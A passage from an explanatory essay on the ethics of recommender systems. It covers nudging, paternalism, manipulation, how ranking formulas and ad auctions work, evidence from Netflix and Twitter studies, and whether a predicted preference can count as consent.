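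Thaler and Sunstein argue that some arrangement of the options is inevitable. A cafeteria has to put its dishes somewhere, and the dishes at eye level will sell better. Hausman and Welch accept that shaping choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable, but insist that deliberate shaping still imposes one person's will on another. Dworkin asks whether diners would choose more autonomously if the manager had put the same dishes in the same places at random. Their deliberation would presumably be the same, but a manager who planned the layout is responsible for it.

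The argument that some design is inevitable gives a streaming company only a limited defence of its recommendations. Maya's home page needs some order, but it could be alphabetical, or start with titles she has saved or those she is most likely to watch. Something also has to happen when an episode ends, but the service could simply stop. The company therefore needs a reason for the order and the default it picked. It also does not have to show her an advert for a sleep aid after midnight.

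Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, observes that paternalistic nudges correct flaws in deliberation through the same mechanisms that cause them. A default that stopped Maya's thriller after each episode would rely on the inertia that now keeps her watching. She might sleep better but be no better at deciding when to stop. Hausman and Welch object less to measures that push people in no particular direction, such as cooling-off periods or requiring an active choice. One example would be a screen that asked Maya whether to continue or stop, without a countdown.

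In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues that nudging is compatible with good reasoning, but that designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' own ends. Maya might carefully compare ten thrillers and pick the best. If the company mainly wanted her to keep watching, her choice would still serve that aim.

### What personalisation adds

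Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, uses the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that is continually adjusted to one person using data. She compares a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which suggests a route to one driver. If the driver ignores the route, the software works out a new one from the car's position and the traffic.

Yeung describes three kinds of adjustment and feedback. The options change as the person's behaviour and surroundings change, the company collects data that it can use for other purposes, and trends across the population alter what each person sees. If Maya skips a thriller, the service can reorder her page, record the skip and use it in predictions about other people. Yeung also stresses scale. A speed hump affects a vehicle or two at a time, whereas Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users in a single experiment on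 whether emotions spread.

Personalisation makes steering harder to resist in one important way, because each refusal helps the company choose its next attempt. It also lets the company tailor an offer to a particular moment. Since everyone sees a different page, Maya cannot easily compare hers with a friend's and notice the steering.

Personalising a recommendation removes no options and doesn't determine whose goals it serves. Google Maps constantly adjusts its route, but the driver still picks the destination. Personalisation can also make help less paternalistic. Reminding a user at a bedtime she picked requires fewer assumptions than messaging every subscriber at 23:00, including nurses about to start a night shift.

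It is also unclear how much personalisation strengthens a nudge. Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily strong, but her argument is conceptual, and she does not measure their effect against that of ordinary nudges. Autoplay, which clearly affected viewing in the Netflix experiment, is a default that needs no personal data.

### Steering for profit

Most commercial steering fails Dworkin's benefit condition. For example, a company that uses autoplay to increase viewing hours isn't doing so for Maya's benefit. Shiffrin's account does not require benevolence, but it does not cover this case either, because the company relies on Maya's inertia without believing that its judgment is better than hers.

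Manipulation is often a better description than paternalism. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), whom Graff quotes, define it as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making", where the hiding is intentional. Suppose a company shows Maya the sleep aid after midnight because its data suggest that tired people buy without comparing prices. This is manipulation by their definition, because she sees an ordinary advert and has no idea why it appeared then.

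The definition fits autoplay less well because the countdown is in full view. If autoplay works against what viewers want, "exploitation" is the better word, since one can take unfair advantage of a weakness openly. A seller who told Maya that the sleep aid costs double after midnight because tired people will pay it would be exploiting her without hiding anything.

An act can be both paternalistic and manipulative, as the subliminal message about brushing teeth is, because paternalism depends on whose good the act is for and manipulation on how the influence works. Dworkin reports disagreement over whether manipulation must be intentional or hidden, and whether the manipulator's motive matters. He also cites experiments in which people on the left supported nudges when the examples had liberal aims and opposed them when the aims were conservative, while people on the right did the reverse.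 People who feel that something is manipulative may therefore be reacting partly to a purpose they dislike.

There is a good case that recommendations are not generally manipulative. Every shop has to decide what to put in its window, customers know it wants to sell them things, and they can usually ignore a suggestion. A true statement that a film is popular gives a customer some reason to try it, even if it also appeals to a wish to follow the crowd. On this view, manipulation occurs only in special circumstances, for example when a ranking secretly depends on something customers would not expect, such as payments from studios, or when a company detects that someone is distressed and chooses that moment to offer relief.

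This seems right about ordinary rankings and most adverts. It is less convincing about how easily people can ignore suggestions. Maya can easily ignore one suggestion, but her service makes them every night and learns from the ones she turns down.

### Putting autonomy at risk

Graff avoids the problem of finding a manipulator by asking about risk instead of intention. He imagines Alice, who has committed to learning French in the evenings. Her social media feed shows her friends at parties, and she begins to feel that her life is dull. An advert for concert tickets then appears, and she buys two. The algorithm has learned that people like her tend to click on these adverts after seeing such posts, and perhaps nobody at the company intended this.

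Graff holds that influencing someone online is wrong if it predictably puts their autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain, unless something outweighs that wrong. He treats this as a form of negligence. Exposing people to asbestos similarly wrongs them, even if nobody can prove that it made a particular person ill.

For Graff, autonomy involves both acting for good reasons and making decisions that fit one's wider commitments. False news can undermine the ability to act for good reasons, because a falsehood is not a good reason. A feed can also lead a person to decisions that don't fit their commitments, even when the reasons it offers are real. If the company told Alice that it showed her the concert because she seemed to want to go out more, she could consider that reason and might agree with it. One concert does her no harm, but if the feed offers her a night out whenever she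 feels insecure, she may never learn French.

Graff thinks this risk is predictable because companies train their algorithms to increase clicks and time spent, whether or not people are acting for good reasons, and because the data can reveal passing moods. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on an internal document in which Facebook staff wrote that the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this information to target adverts.

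The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require knowing what a company intended, but the evidence for it is weak. Graff offers his examples as illustrations and acknowledges that findings on social media and self-esteem are inconclusive, whereas researchers have measured the link between asbestos and cancer. He also needs a comparison with what people would otherwise have done, since novels with cliffhangers keep people up at night too. Experiments that switch a feature off, as the autoplay study did, can provide part of that comparison, but they would also need to ask people whether their evenings had gone as they wanted.

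### Five acts compared

The table applies these accounts to five things Maya's company might do without asking her. It ranks titles by her predicted taste to keep her as a customer. It uses autoplay to increase viewing. It uses data on her late nights to time an advert for a sleep aid. It sends a bedtime reminder because it thinks she should sleep more. For the same reason, it removes thrillers from her home page and search results after 23:00 without telling her.

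| Act | Paternalistic for Dworkin? | Paternalistic for Shiffrin or Quong? | Manipulative for Susser and colleagues? | Risk to autonomy, following Graff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | No. It interferes little, and the company is not acting for her good. | No. It saves her time without doubting her judgment. | Only if the company hides what the ranking depends on. | Low, but higher if the ranking aims only at viewing time. |
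| Automatic play | No. The company wants viewing hours. | No. The company does not claim to know better. | Doubtful, since she can see the countdown. It may be exploitation. | Considerable if she often watches more than she meant to. |
| Targeted advert | No. The company wants a sale. | No, for the same reason as automatic play. | Yes, if the company secretly times it for when she is tired. | Low for one advert, higher if they keep appearing on bad nights. |
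| Bedtime reminder | No. A reminder does not interfere. | Yes for Quong if the company doubts her self-control. Probably not for Shiffrin, since Maya still decides. | No. Its purpose is obvious. | Low. It may help her keep to her plans. |
| Hiding an item for her good | Yes. The company misleads her about what she can watch. | Yes for both. | Yes. The company conceals what it has done. | High. She cannot consider what she cannot find. |

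Small changes to these acts can change whether they count as paternalistic. If the company moved thrillers down the page after eleven to help Maya sleep, the ranking would resemble Click-Gap. Dworkin would probably still find too little interference to call it paternalistic, but Quong would call it paternalistic if the company doubted that she could stop watching on her own. Maya would have trouble telling this ranking from an ordinary one, because she would see only a list of films either way.

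Whether the bedtime reminder is paternalistic depends on its manner as well as its motive. Cholbi cites the philosopher George Tsai, who argues that people can offer good reasons disrespectfully, for example by pressing for a quick decision. A single line giving the time lets Maya make up her own mind. A message every ten minutes about how tired she will be gives her no more information and suggests that the company does not trust her to use what she has. Rubel and colleagues mention that notifications from the language app Duolingo sometimes include a guilt trip, and a bedtime reminder could easily do the same.

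## How does a recommender system infer what someone wants, and how well?

A company would start from the same records of what Maya has watched whether it wanted her to go to bed or stay up. The details vary between companies, but the main steps for turning those records into a ranked page are much the same for films, posts and adverts.

### From viewing records to a ranked page

Services begin by logging behaviour. Some signals are explicit, such as a like or a thumbs down, but most are implicit, such as finishing an episode or scrolling past a post. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal AI agents, draws on over a million anonymised records of social media activity from Meta. About 5% of the signals were explicit, and nearly 64% of the records were skips. A skip may mean that someone disliked a post, or that they were distracted or in a hurry.

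Jiang and colleagues therefore ignored isolated skips and looked for repeated evidence. They counted an explicit signal as one point and an implicit one as half a point. A passing interest required three points, while a lasting preference based on implicit signals required 50. Under these rules, Maya's service would record a passing interest in thrillers after she finished six and a lasting one after she finished a hundred. The thresholds suit a feed in which people see thousands of posts a month, so a streaming service would need lower ones. It would still make sense for the service to wait for repeated signals, because one late night of viewing is weak evidence of a taste.

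The next step is to represent viewers and titles as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The data form a table with a row for each viewer and a column for each title. Most cells are empty because nobody has watched more than a small part of the catalogue. A method called matrix factorisation gives every viewer and title a short vector. To predict how well a viewer and a title match, the software multiplies the first number in one vector by the first in the other, does the same with the remaining pairs, and adds up the results. It adjusts all the vectors until these sums come close to the values in the filled cells, then uses the vectors to fill in the rest.

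Suppose each vector has two numbers. Maya's is (0.9, 0.2), a new thriller's is (0.8, 0.1) and a documentary's is (0.1, 0.9). The thriller scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 for her, and the documentary scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27. The first number has something to do with suspense, but nobody has to tell the software that, and in real systems individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning. Titles get similar vectors when similar people watch them. In a study of Netflix, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) learned title vectors purely from viewing. "Despicable Me 4" came out close to "Sonic the Hedgehog 2" and far from the adult drama "A Man in Full".

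In its basic form, matrix factorisation gives Maya one vector for all occasions. A sequence model takes the titles she has watched, in order, and calculates a fresh vector from them, giving some more weight than others. Last night's thriller can then count for more than one from last winter. The model also suits large services because it needs to store what it has learned about each title but not a separate vector for each viewer. Netflix relied on matrix factorisation a decade ago and has since adopted newer methods. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, X (formerly Twitter) now ranks posts with a transformer, the type of sequence model behind most chatbots.

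The software then predicts how likely Maya is to respond in particular ways, such as starting a title or sharing a post. The company gives each response a weight, and the software multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds the results into one score. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that in 2023 Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its formula. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, quoted an early interpretation of the weights in which one reply counted the same as 27 retweets.

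In August 2026, X published the weights it uses to rank posts. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, so a 1% chance that a reader will copy the link adds as much to the post's score as a 40% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the weight on each predicted second of viewing as 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a certain like. X makes further adjustments before the final ranking, including a bonus for new authors and measures to keep the feed varied.

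The predictions can be accurate even if the weights are bad for the reader. If the software correctly predicts that a post will provoke Maya into an angry reply, a positive weight on replies moves that post up her feed, and better prediction would make this happen more reliably.

### A documentary and a thriller

Suppose Maya's service must choose which of two titles to show first, and all its predictions are correct. The second-to-last column is the chance that she starts each title times the minutes she would watch, and the last column is the chance that she starts it times the chance that she would be glad afterwards.

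| Title | Chance she starts it | Minutes if she starts | Chance she is glad afterwards | Expected minutes | Expected glad viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.20 | 40 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.18 |
| Thriller | 0.30 | 40 | 0.4 | 12 | 0.12 |

A service that ranks by expected minutes puts the thriller first, while one that ranks by expected glad viewings puts the documentary first. The thriller leads by 4 minutes and the documentary by 0.06 glad viewings, so a service that combines the two measures would put the documentary first only if the company valued a glad viewing at more than about 67 minutes of watching. Viewing data can't determine whether 67 minutes is too many, because that depends on what the company is trying to achieve.

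Counting glad viewings ignores how glad Maya is and the viewings she regrets. If the service subtracted one for every viewing that did not leave her glad, the documentary would score 0.16 and the thriller −0.06. Recommending nothing would then score better than recommending the thriller, which seems too harsh for a programme she enjoys four times out of ten.

The chance that Maya will be glad is also much harder to estimate than the other figures. Her service records every start and every minute, but it has to ask people whether they were glad. If the true figure for the thriller were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the thriller would win on both measures, and a service with only a few answers could easily be off by that much. A company may therefore rank by minutes simply because it has reliable data on them, even if it cares whether Maya enjoys her evening.

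### What an advert auction predicts

For adverts, the calculation also includes a bid. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?* gives Facebook's formula as the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated action rate, plus a figure for the advert's quality. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy. The marketing agency Power Digital explains that the advert with the highest total wins, even if another advert has a higher bid.

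Suppose the seller of a sleep aid bids $20 for a purchase, and the software puts Maya's chance of buying at 1%. Multiplying the two gives 20 cents. A car maker bids $60 for a test drive, but the software puts her chance of booking one at only 0.2%, which gives 12 cents. If the adverts are of equal quality, the sleep aid wins even though its seller bid a third as much as the car maker.

In the afternoon, Maya's chance of buying the sleep aid might be only 0.4%. That chance multiplied by the bid would fall to 8 cents, and the car maker would win. She would therefore see the sleep aid mainly late at night, even if nobody at either company had decided to target tired people. This makes the timing harder to call manipulative if manipulation requires someone to hide an influence intentionally. Graff's account of negligence fits this case better, because a company can foresee that such an auction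 will show people ads in their weak moments.

Search adverts work similarly. Google's *The ad auction* lists the bid, the quality of the advert and website, and the context of the search among the factors that determine an advert's position. The quality figure gives advertisers a reason not to annoy people. But Facebook multiplies the bid by a prediction of what Maya will do, so a purchase she regrets counts the same as one she is happy with, unless the regret later affects the quality figure.

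### What better predictions are worth to Netflix

Zielnicki and colleagues estimated how much the current Netflix recommender adds to viewing. They analysed about two million US users over 35 days in early 2025, when about 7,000 titles were available. Their model gives each title a value for each viewer, based on viewing history, and adds a bonus if the title is recommended to that viewer, which depends on how prominently it is placed. In the model, the viewer then either picks a title or watches nothing that day.

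Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers, so a viewer who watches a recommended thriller might have watched it anyway. To separate taste from the effect of the recommendation, the researchers used small random variations that Netflix builds into its rankings to learn from them. They also ran a five-week experiment, with about a million users in each group, that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did switch to.

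The researchers then simulated three replacements for the current system. Matrix factorisation would have reduced engagement by 4%, showing everyone the most popular titles by 12%, and random recommendations by 16%. The first two would also have concentrated viewing on far fewer titles. The matrix factorisation system was a basic, untuned version, so 4% may exaggerate the progress since 2015. But Zielnicki and colleagues think their figures are probably too low overall, because viewers would come to trust a worse recommender less.

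The 16% loss is compatible with the older estimate that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed, because a viewer who picks a recommended title might have found something else to watch without the recommendation. Viewers in the simulation could still search, and they kept the row of titles they had already started.

The study also compared people who receive a recommendation for a title with average viewers who do not, and divided the difference in how likely they are to watch it into three parts. Selection accounted for 51.3%, because Netflix recommends titles to people who are already more likely to watch them. Exposure, the effect of recommending a title to an average viewer, accounted for 6.8%. It roughly tripled the viewer's chance of watching, but that chance was so low that the increase was small. Targeting, which is how much more a recommendation affects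 the people Netflix chooses than it would affect an average viewer, accounted for the remaining 41.9%.

Netflix is evidently good at finding people whom a recommendation will influence. Such a person could be a viewer delighted to discover a film she would never have found, or one who cannot resist another thriller at midnight. "Engagement" in this study means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day, so Maya's evening would count the same whether she stopped after one episode or four.

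Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor. This warrants some caution about the size of the gains, though the large experiment is reassuring. The researchers expect customers who stay longer to be better off, but they decline to make precise claims about viewers' welfare, because people can watch more for reasons that are good or bad for them.

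### Why longer sessions can leave a viewer worse off

The two-self model by Kleinberg and colleagues also gives the viewer's gain or loss from a session. As before, p measures how tempting the episodes are, and q how long the forward-looking self goes on benefiting. Let v be the average value of an episode while she still benefits, and W the value of whatever else she could do with the time. If she watches at all, her expected net benefit is

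(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term covers the episodes she wants. The second covers those she watches only because the impulsive self is in control. She loses W on each of these and gains nothing. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is two thirds, so she wants three episodes on average. The company now makes its programmes more tempting but no better.

| p | Average session | Net benefit to the viewer |
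|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 episodes | 3 |
| 1/2 | 4 episodes | 2 |
| 2/3 | 5 episodes | 1 |
| 3/4 | 6 episodes | 0 |

If p rises above three quarters, the viewer's forward-looking self expects to lose by starting, so the viewer stays away. The company would see sessions double in length and then its keenest customer leave without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that produces the longest sessions always leaves the viewer with no net benefit.

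In the model, shorter sessions are not necessarily better either. If more tempting programmes are also more enjoyable, a viewer's benefit can rise with her viewing time at first, and fall only when the programmes become too tempting. The effect of autoplay also depends on the programmes, just as a host who automatically refills a guest's bowl does better to fill it with salad than with crisps.

The abrupt departure depends on the optimistic assumption that the viewer can foresee how her evenings will go. If Maya believes every night that she will stop after one episode, she may keep coming back long after doing so has begun to make her worse off. In that case, a company that waited for customers to leave before worrying about their welfare would act too late.

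*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) suggests why temptation might grow without anyone intending it. Quick emotional reactions are frequent and fairly consistent from person to person, which makes them easier to predict than considered judgments. Software trained to predict behaviour therefore learns them best, and its recommendations then produce more of the same behaviour to learn from. The argument is conceptual and probably overstates the contrast, because habits that aren't impulsive, such as watching a documentary every Sunday after lunch, are easy to predict too.

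### How patient a viewer must be

Maya could try to teach the service by refusing thrillers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this would be worthwhile for her. The model has two kinds of item, a tempting one that holds people longer and another that Maya finds more rewarding. Her forward-looking self decides whether to start an item, and her impulsive self determines how long she stays. The company tries to maximize viewing, and it updates its estimate of what kind of viewer she is each time she accepts or refuses an item.

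Refusing costs Maya something, because she would have got some enjoyment from the thriller. It pays off later if the company starts to show her documentaries. The hard case arises when so many other viewers really do prefer thrillers that the company keeps recommending them until she gives it clear evidence that she is different. She then gains by refusing only if the number of recommendations she looks ahead is greater than

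r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)),

where r(b) is her reward from the documentary and r(a) is her reward from the thriller. With rewards of 10 and 8, the threshold is five recommendations. She gives up 8 now, and each documentary that replaces a thriller later gains her 2, so she needs four of those to break even. With rewards of 10 and 9.5 the threshold is 20. A viewer who looks less far ahead keeps accepting thrillers, and the company never learns that she would have preferred something else.

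The second case does little harm on any one evening, since the viewer gets 9.5 instead of 10. But the loss adds up over years, and people are least likely to act on small differences.

An easy way to object would help. Suppose Maya can press a button to show that she is not interested, and the effort of pressing it lowers her reward by 1. Suppose also that she would watch the thriller for twice as long as the documentary. With rewards of 10 and 8, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5, because she can send a clear signal without giving up every thriller. The result assumes that viewers know what each item is worth to them and that the company knows how each kind of viewer behaves. Teaching a real service is probably harder, since Maya cannot see what effect each refusal had. She must also go without things she would enjoy before the service offers her what she wants, which is an odd form of support.

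### Comparing behaviour with what people say

These models show that people's behaviour can differ from their preferences, but not by how much. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether people also preferred the tweets that this ranking chose.

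In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Twitter's engagement ranking gave readers slightly more of what they said they wanted overall, as they rated the tweets it selected 0.06 standard deviations higher. But it gave them less of what they wanted in politics, where they rated its selections 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and readers felt angrier after reading them.

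An average difference of 0.06 is tiny for a system that predicts behaviour in such detail, and it does little to explain why people stayed longer. But the audit does not show that the extra time was wasted. Participants rated tweets one at a time in a survey, whereas someone using the site can scroll past most tweets and enjoy the few that remain. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit covers two weeks in 2023, before X adopted its present model and weights.

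Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that made very frequent posters and toxic posts less prominent. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed exposed people to less toxic content without reducing their enjoyment, which suggests that much of what engagement ranking promotes is not what people come for.

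Many news apps ask new users to choose the topics that interest them. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined one app's records from January to June 2026 and, for 698 users, compared the categories they had chosen with the articles they opened. The category a user clicked most often was among their stated interests in 77% of cases.

Much of that agreement could arise by chance. When Park gave each person someone else's list of interests, the match was still 62%. A stricter measure compares the interests a person names with their three most clicked categories, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on either. Someone who names four interests, only one of which is among their three most clicked categories, scores one sixth. The average was 0.23, against 0.16 with other people's lists. It was 0.31 among people with at least ten clicks, so some of the mismatch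 comes from having too few clicks to judge by.

Park's records give good reasons to doubt that clicks show what people like, so the low overlap may not mean that people don't know their own preferences. About 65% of clicks came through headline sections of the app, so they partly reflect which articles were displayed prominently. Only 11% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in that day's personal recommendation list, compared with the 9% expected by chance. A click also records only that someone opened an article, not whether they read to the end or closed it in disgust after one line.

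### What people's answers leave out

Asking people what they want and ranking accordingly would be a convenient solution if it worked. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering about 20 tweets for each participant according to that person's answers. The resulting feeds contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement ranking, and readers felt happier.

The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other. Participants had mostly asked for less of what annoyed them. The pool of tweets was small, and Twitter had chosen about half of them for engagement, so participants may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

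An earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the reverse for race and religion. Engagement ranking favoured people's own groups, and ranking by stated preference reduced the bias. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, and not just a reflex that people would correct on reflection. People's considered preferences may therefore not always be more generous than their clicks.

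Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side, but it added a standard that the participants had not chosen. Although many people would welcome that standard, a company that applies it can no longer say that it only gives users what they asked for.

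Stated interests also miss things that people cannot foresee. A reader who selects sport and business when she installs a news app may still want to read about an earthquake. Park concludes that stated preferences are informative but incomplete, and capture general interests better than the range of what people read from day to day. Behaviour can fill some of these gaps. Maya cannot ask for films by a director she has never heard of, but the service may find them through viewers with similar histories.

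Answering questions also takes effort, and most people won't do it often, as the unanswered prompts on MovieLens showed. A service could instead ask a small share of its viewers the next morning whether they were glad they had watched something, and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. It could get the 0.9 for Maya's documentary and the 0.4 for her thriller this way. Ranking by these predictions would probably serve her better than ranking by minutes watched, but the service wouldn't have asked Maya herself, and she might disagree with the model's prediction.

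## Can an inferred preference count as consent?

Suppose a maker of sleep aids asks Maya's streaming service for a list of the nights she watched past midnight, and offers her a free month of viewing in return. The service runs a model that predicts a 95% chance she would agree, and sends the list without asking her. Maya would in fact have said yes.

It would be odd to say that she consented, even though the company guessed her preference correctly and she has a free month. Explaining why takes some work, because philosophers disagree about what consent is.

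### What consent does

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines someone who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a car. The owner's agreement removes the traveller's duty not to take it. Taking the car could still be wrong for another reason, for example if the owner's family badly needs it and the trip is unimportant, but it no longer wrongs the owner as theft would. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, finds it remarkable that a mere nod can remove a barrier to what other people may do.

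A preference doesn't give permission. The owner might hope that the traveller takes her car and catches the flight, without having allowed it. She might also lend the car out of friendship, without caring whether anyone drives it. So a company can't tell what Maya has allowed just from knowing what she wants.

Consent also has limits. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets one person into her home has not allowed anyone else to enter, nor has she allowed her guest to kiss her. If Maya lets the company use her viewing history to rank films, she has not let it send that history to a seller of sleep aids. The fact that she likes thrillers doesn't determine who may act on that preference or how.

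Many recommendations need no consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts two doctors. One commits a serious wrong by examining a man's testicles for cancer without permission. The other looks carefully at a mole on the man's cheek from across the desk, and may not need to ask. Putting a thriller at the top of Maya's page is more like looking at the mole. The company needs her consent for acts that would otherwise wrong her, such as charging her card or passing on a record of her nights.

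### A state of mind or an act of communication

On the mental state view, a person consents by forming a certain attitude, such as deciding to waive a claim. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) argues that consent consists only of this attitude. Telling the other person is useful, but it only reports a permission that already exists. Tom Dougherty defends the behavioural view, on which the person must also communicate the permission.

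Dougherty compares consent to promising. A promise creates a duty for the person who makes it, and consent releases someone else from a duty. Nobody can make a promise without communicating it, so he expects that nobody can consent without communicating either. Defenders of the mental state view prefer a comparison with abandoning property, which they think an owner can do just by deciding to. Renzo objects that both sides assume what they need to prove, since only someone who already thinks consent requires communication would model it on promising.

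Some versions of the behavioural view require the other person to understand the message. An owner's power to lend her bicycle would then depend on whether her email landed in a spam folder. Victor Tadros avoids this problem by requiring only an attempt to communicate. Renzo thinks consent doesn't require even an attempt. He imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father can't contact him, but he doesn't want his son to become a thief, so he decides to let him have the money. Renzo believes the father can honestly tell the police it wasn't theft.

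Others might say that the father has simply forgiven his son. Renzo himself calls such consent defective, because the son would have taken the money whatever his father decided. The son still owes his father something, perhaps an apology or an explanation.

### A correct guess that nobody put to Maya

On the behavioural view, Maya did not consent to the company sending the list. She pressed play on a thriller at midnight, which did not communicate permission for a sleep-aid company to have her records. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that valid consent requires a person to understand that she is giving it, how to give or refuse it, and what she is agreeing to. Maya understood none of this about the list because she didn't know it existed.

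The mental state view looks more promising for the company because it doesn't require Maya to say anything, but she must actually have formed an attitude, and she has never thought about the sleep-aid company. Even an accurate prediction that she would have agreed if asked cannot supply the missing consent. If she had seen the offer, decided to accept it and fallen asleep before pressing the button, she would have consented on this view, and an accurate prediction would be good evidence that she had.

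On Renzo's account, the company might still owe Maya an explanation despite her silent decision. If it would have sent the list whatever she had decided, it was no more sensitive to her permission than the son was to his father's. A model that reliably tracked people's decisions to waive their claims might be more sensitive to their permission, but Maya's service tracks what she watches.

Philosophers usually value consent because it gives people control over what others may do to them. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, suggests that consent is also valuable because it lets people reach a shared understanding, which requires an actual exchange. Maya and the company have no such understanding, however well the company knows her tastes, because only the company knows that anything has happened.

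### Silence and presumption

People can sometimes consent by saying nothing. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons describes a chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be at an unusual time and asks for objections. When nobody speaks, the members have tacitly agreed. Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only if the members know it will be taken as agreement, have a reasonable period in which to object, and know when that period ends. Objecting must also be easy, and its consequences must not be extremely bad for them.

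Maya's silence about the list meets none of the first three conditions because nobody invited her to object. The company could come closer to meeting them by emailing her that it will send the list on 1 March unless she clicks a link. If she reads the email and doesn't click, she may well have agreed. If she never opens it, she doesn't know that the company will treat her silence as agreement, and the company can't tell from its records which of these happened. *Consent* (Simmons, 1998) also requires binding consent to be free of coercion, undue influence and exploitation, so Maya's consent might not be binding if the company timed the email for when she was exhausted, even if she read it.

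Presumed consent is a looser idea. Doctors who operate on an unconscious accident victim presume that she would agree, but only until she wakes up and they can ask her. Since 2020, English law has treated most adults as agreeing to donate their organs after death unless they have opted out. One defence of this rule is that people who know about it and don't opt out have tacitly consented, in which case Simmons's conditions apply. Another is that most people want to donate. This prediction about the population may justify the rule because organs save lives, but it doesn't show that any particular person gave permission.

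### What Maya would have said

The company's remaining argument is that Maya would have agreed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who analysed paternalism) raised the classic objection to such arguments in the 1970s, when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know it was valuable. If he learns its worth on Tuesday, nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

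Maya might similarly have accepted the free month on Monday and refused it on Tuesday, after reading that the sleep-aid company sells its customer lists. If she had signed on Monday, she might be bound by that agreement. Since she signed nothing, the company has no agreement to enforce. Dworkin accepted that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to reasons for thinking an arrangement is fair, but those reasons then have to justify the arrangement on their own. The company can argue that a free month is a good deal, but Maya can reply that she wants to decide that for herself.

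David Enoch offered a partial defence of hypothetical consent in 2017. He distinguishes two things that people value as autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over some part of one's life, and non-alienation is having a life that fits one's own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent cannot replace an actual decision where sovereignty matters, but it can show whether an act fits a person's commitments. If an unconscious woman has been a devout Jehovah's Witness all her life, the fact that she would refuse a blood transfusion matters even if she never put that in writing.

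*Informed Consent* cites Enoch for the idea that someone with sovereignty keeps the final say even when badly informed. A patient may refuse a safe and beneficial operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and doctors still may not force it on him. If a model predicted that he would be glad afterwards, the doctors would have an excellent reason to explain the operation again, but not permission to operate. Who may see a record of Maya's nights matters far less than surgery, but that also seems to be her decision.

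### Predicting what patients want

Medicine has the most developed debate about acting on predicted preferences because doctors often cannot ask the patient. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to make an important decision when doctors needed one. A surrogate, usually a relative, then decides for them.

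Surrogates are supposed to apply three standards in order. They first look for what the patient said in advance, ideally in an advance directive, a document that records which treatments she would want or who should decide for her. If she left no instructions, they use substituted judgment, which means trying to choose as she would have, given her values and past decisions. If they know nothing about her values, they choose what seems best for her. Substituted judgment resembles the "best interpretation" standard from disability law.

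A review of studies that used hypothetical scenarios found that surrogates using substituted judgment were wrong about what the person wanted in about a third of cases. Many relatives also find these decisions distressing, and feel guilty and unsure whether they decided correctly.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to help make treatment decisions for incapacitated patients. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what someone with the patient's characteristics would choose.

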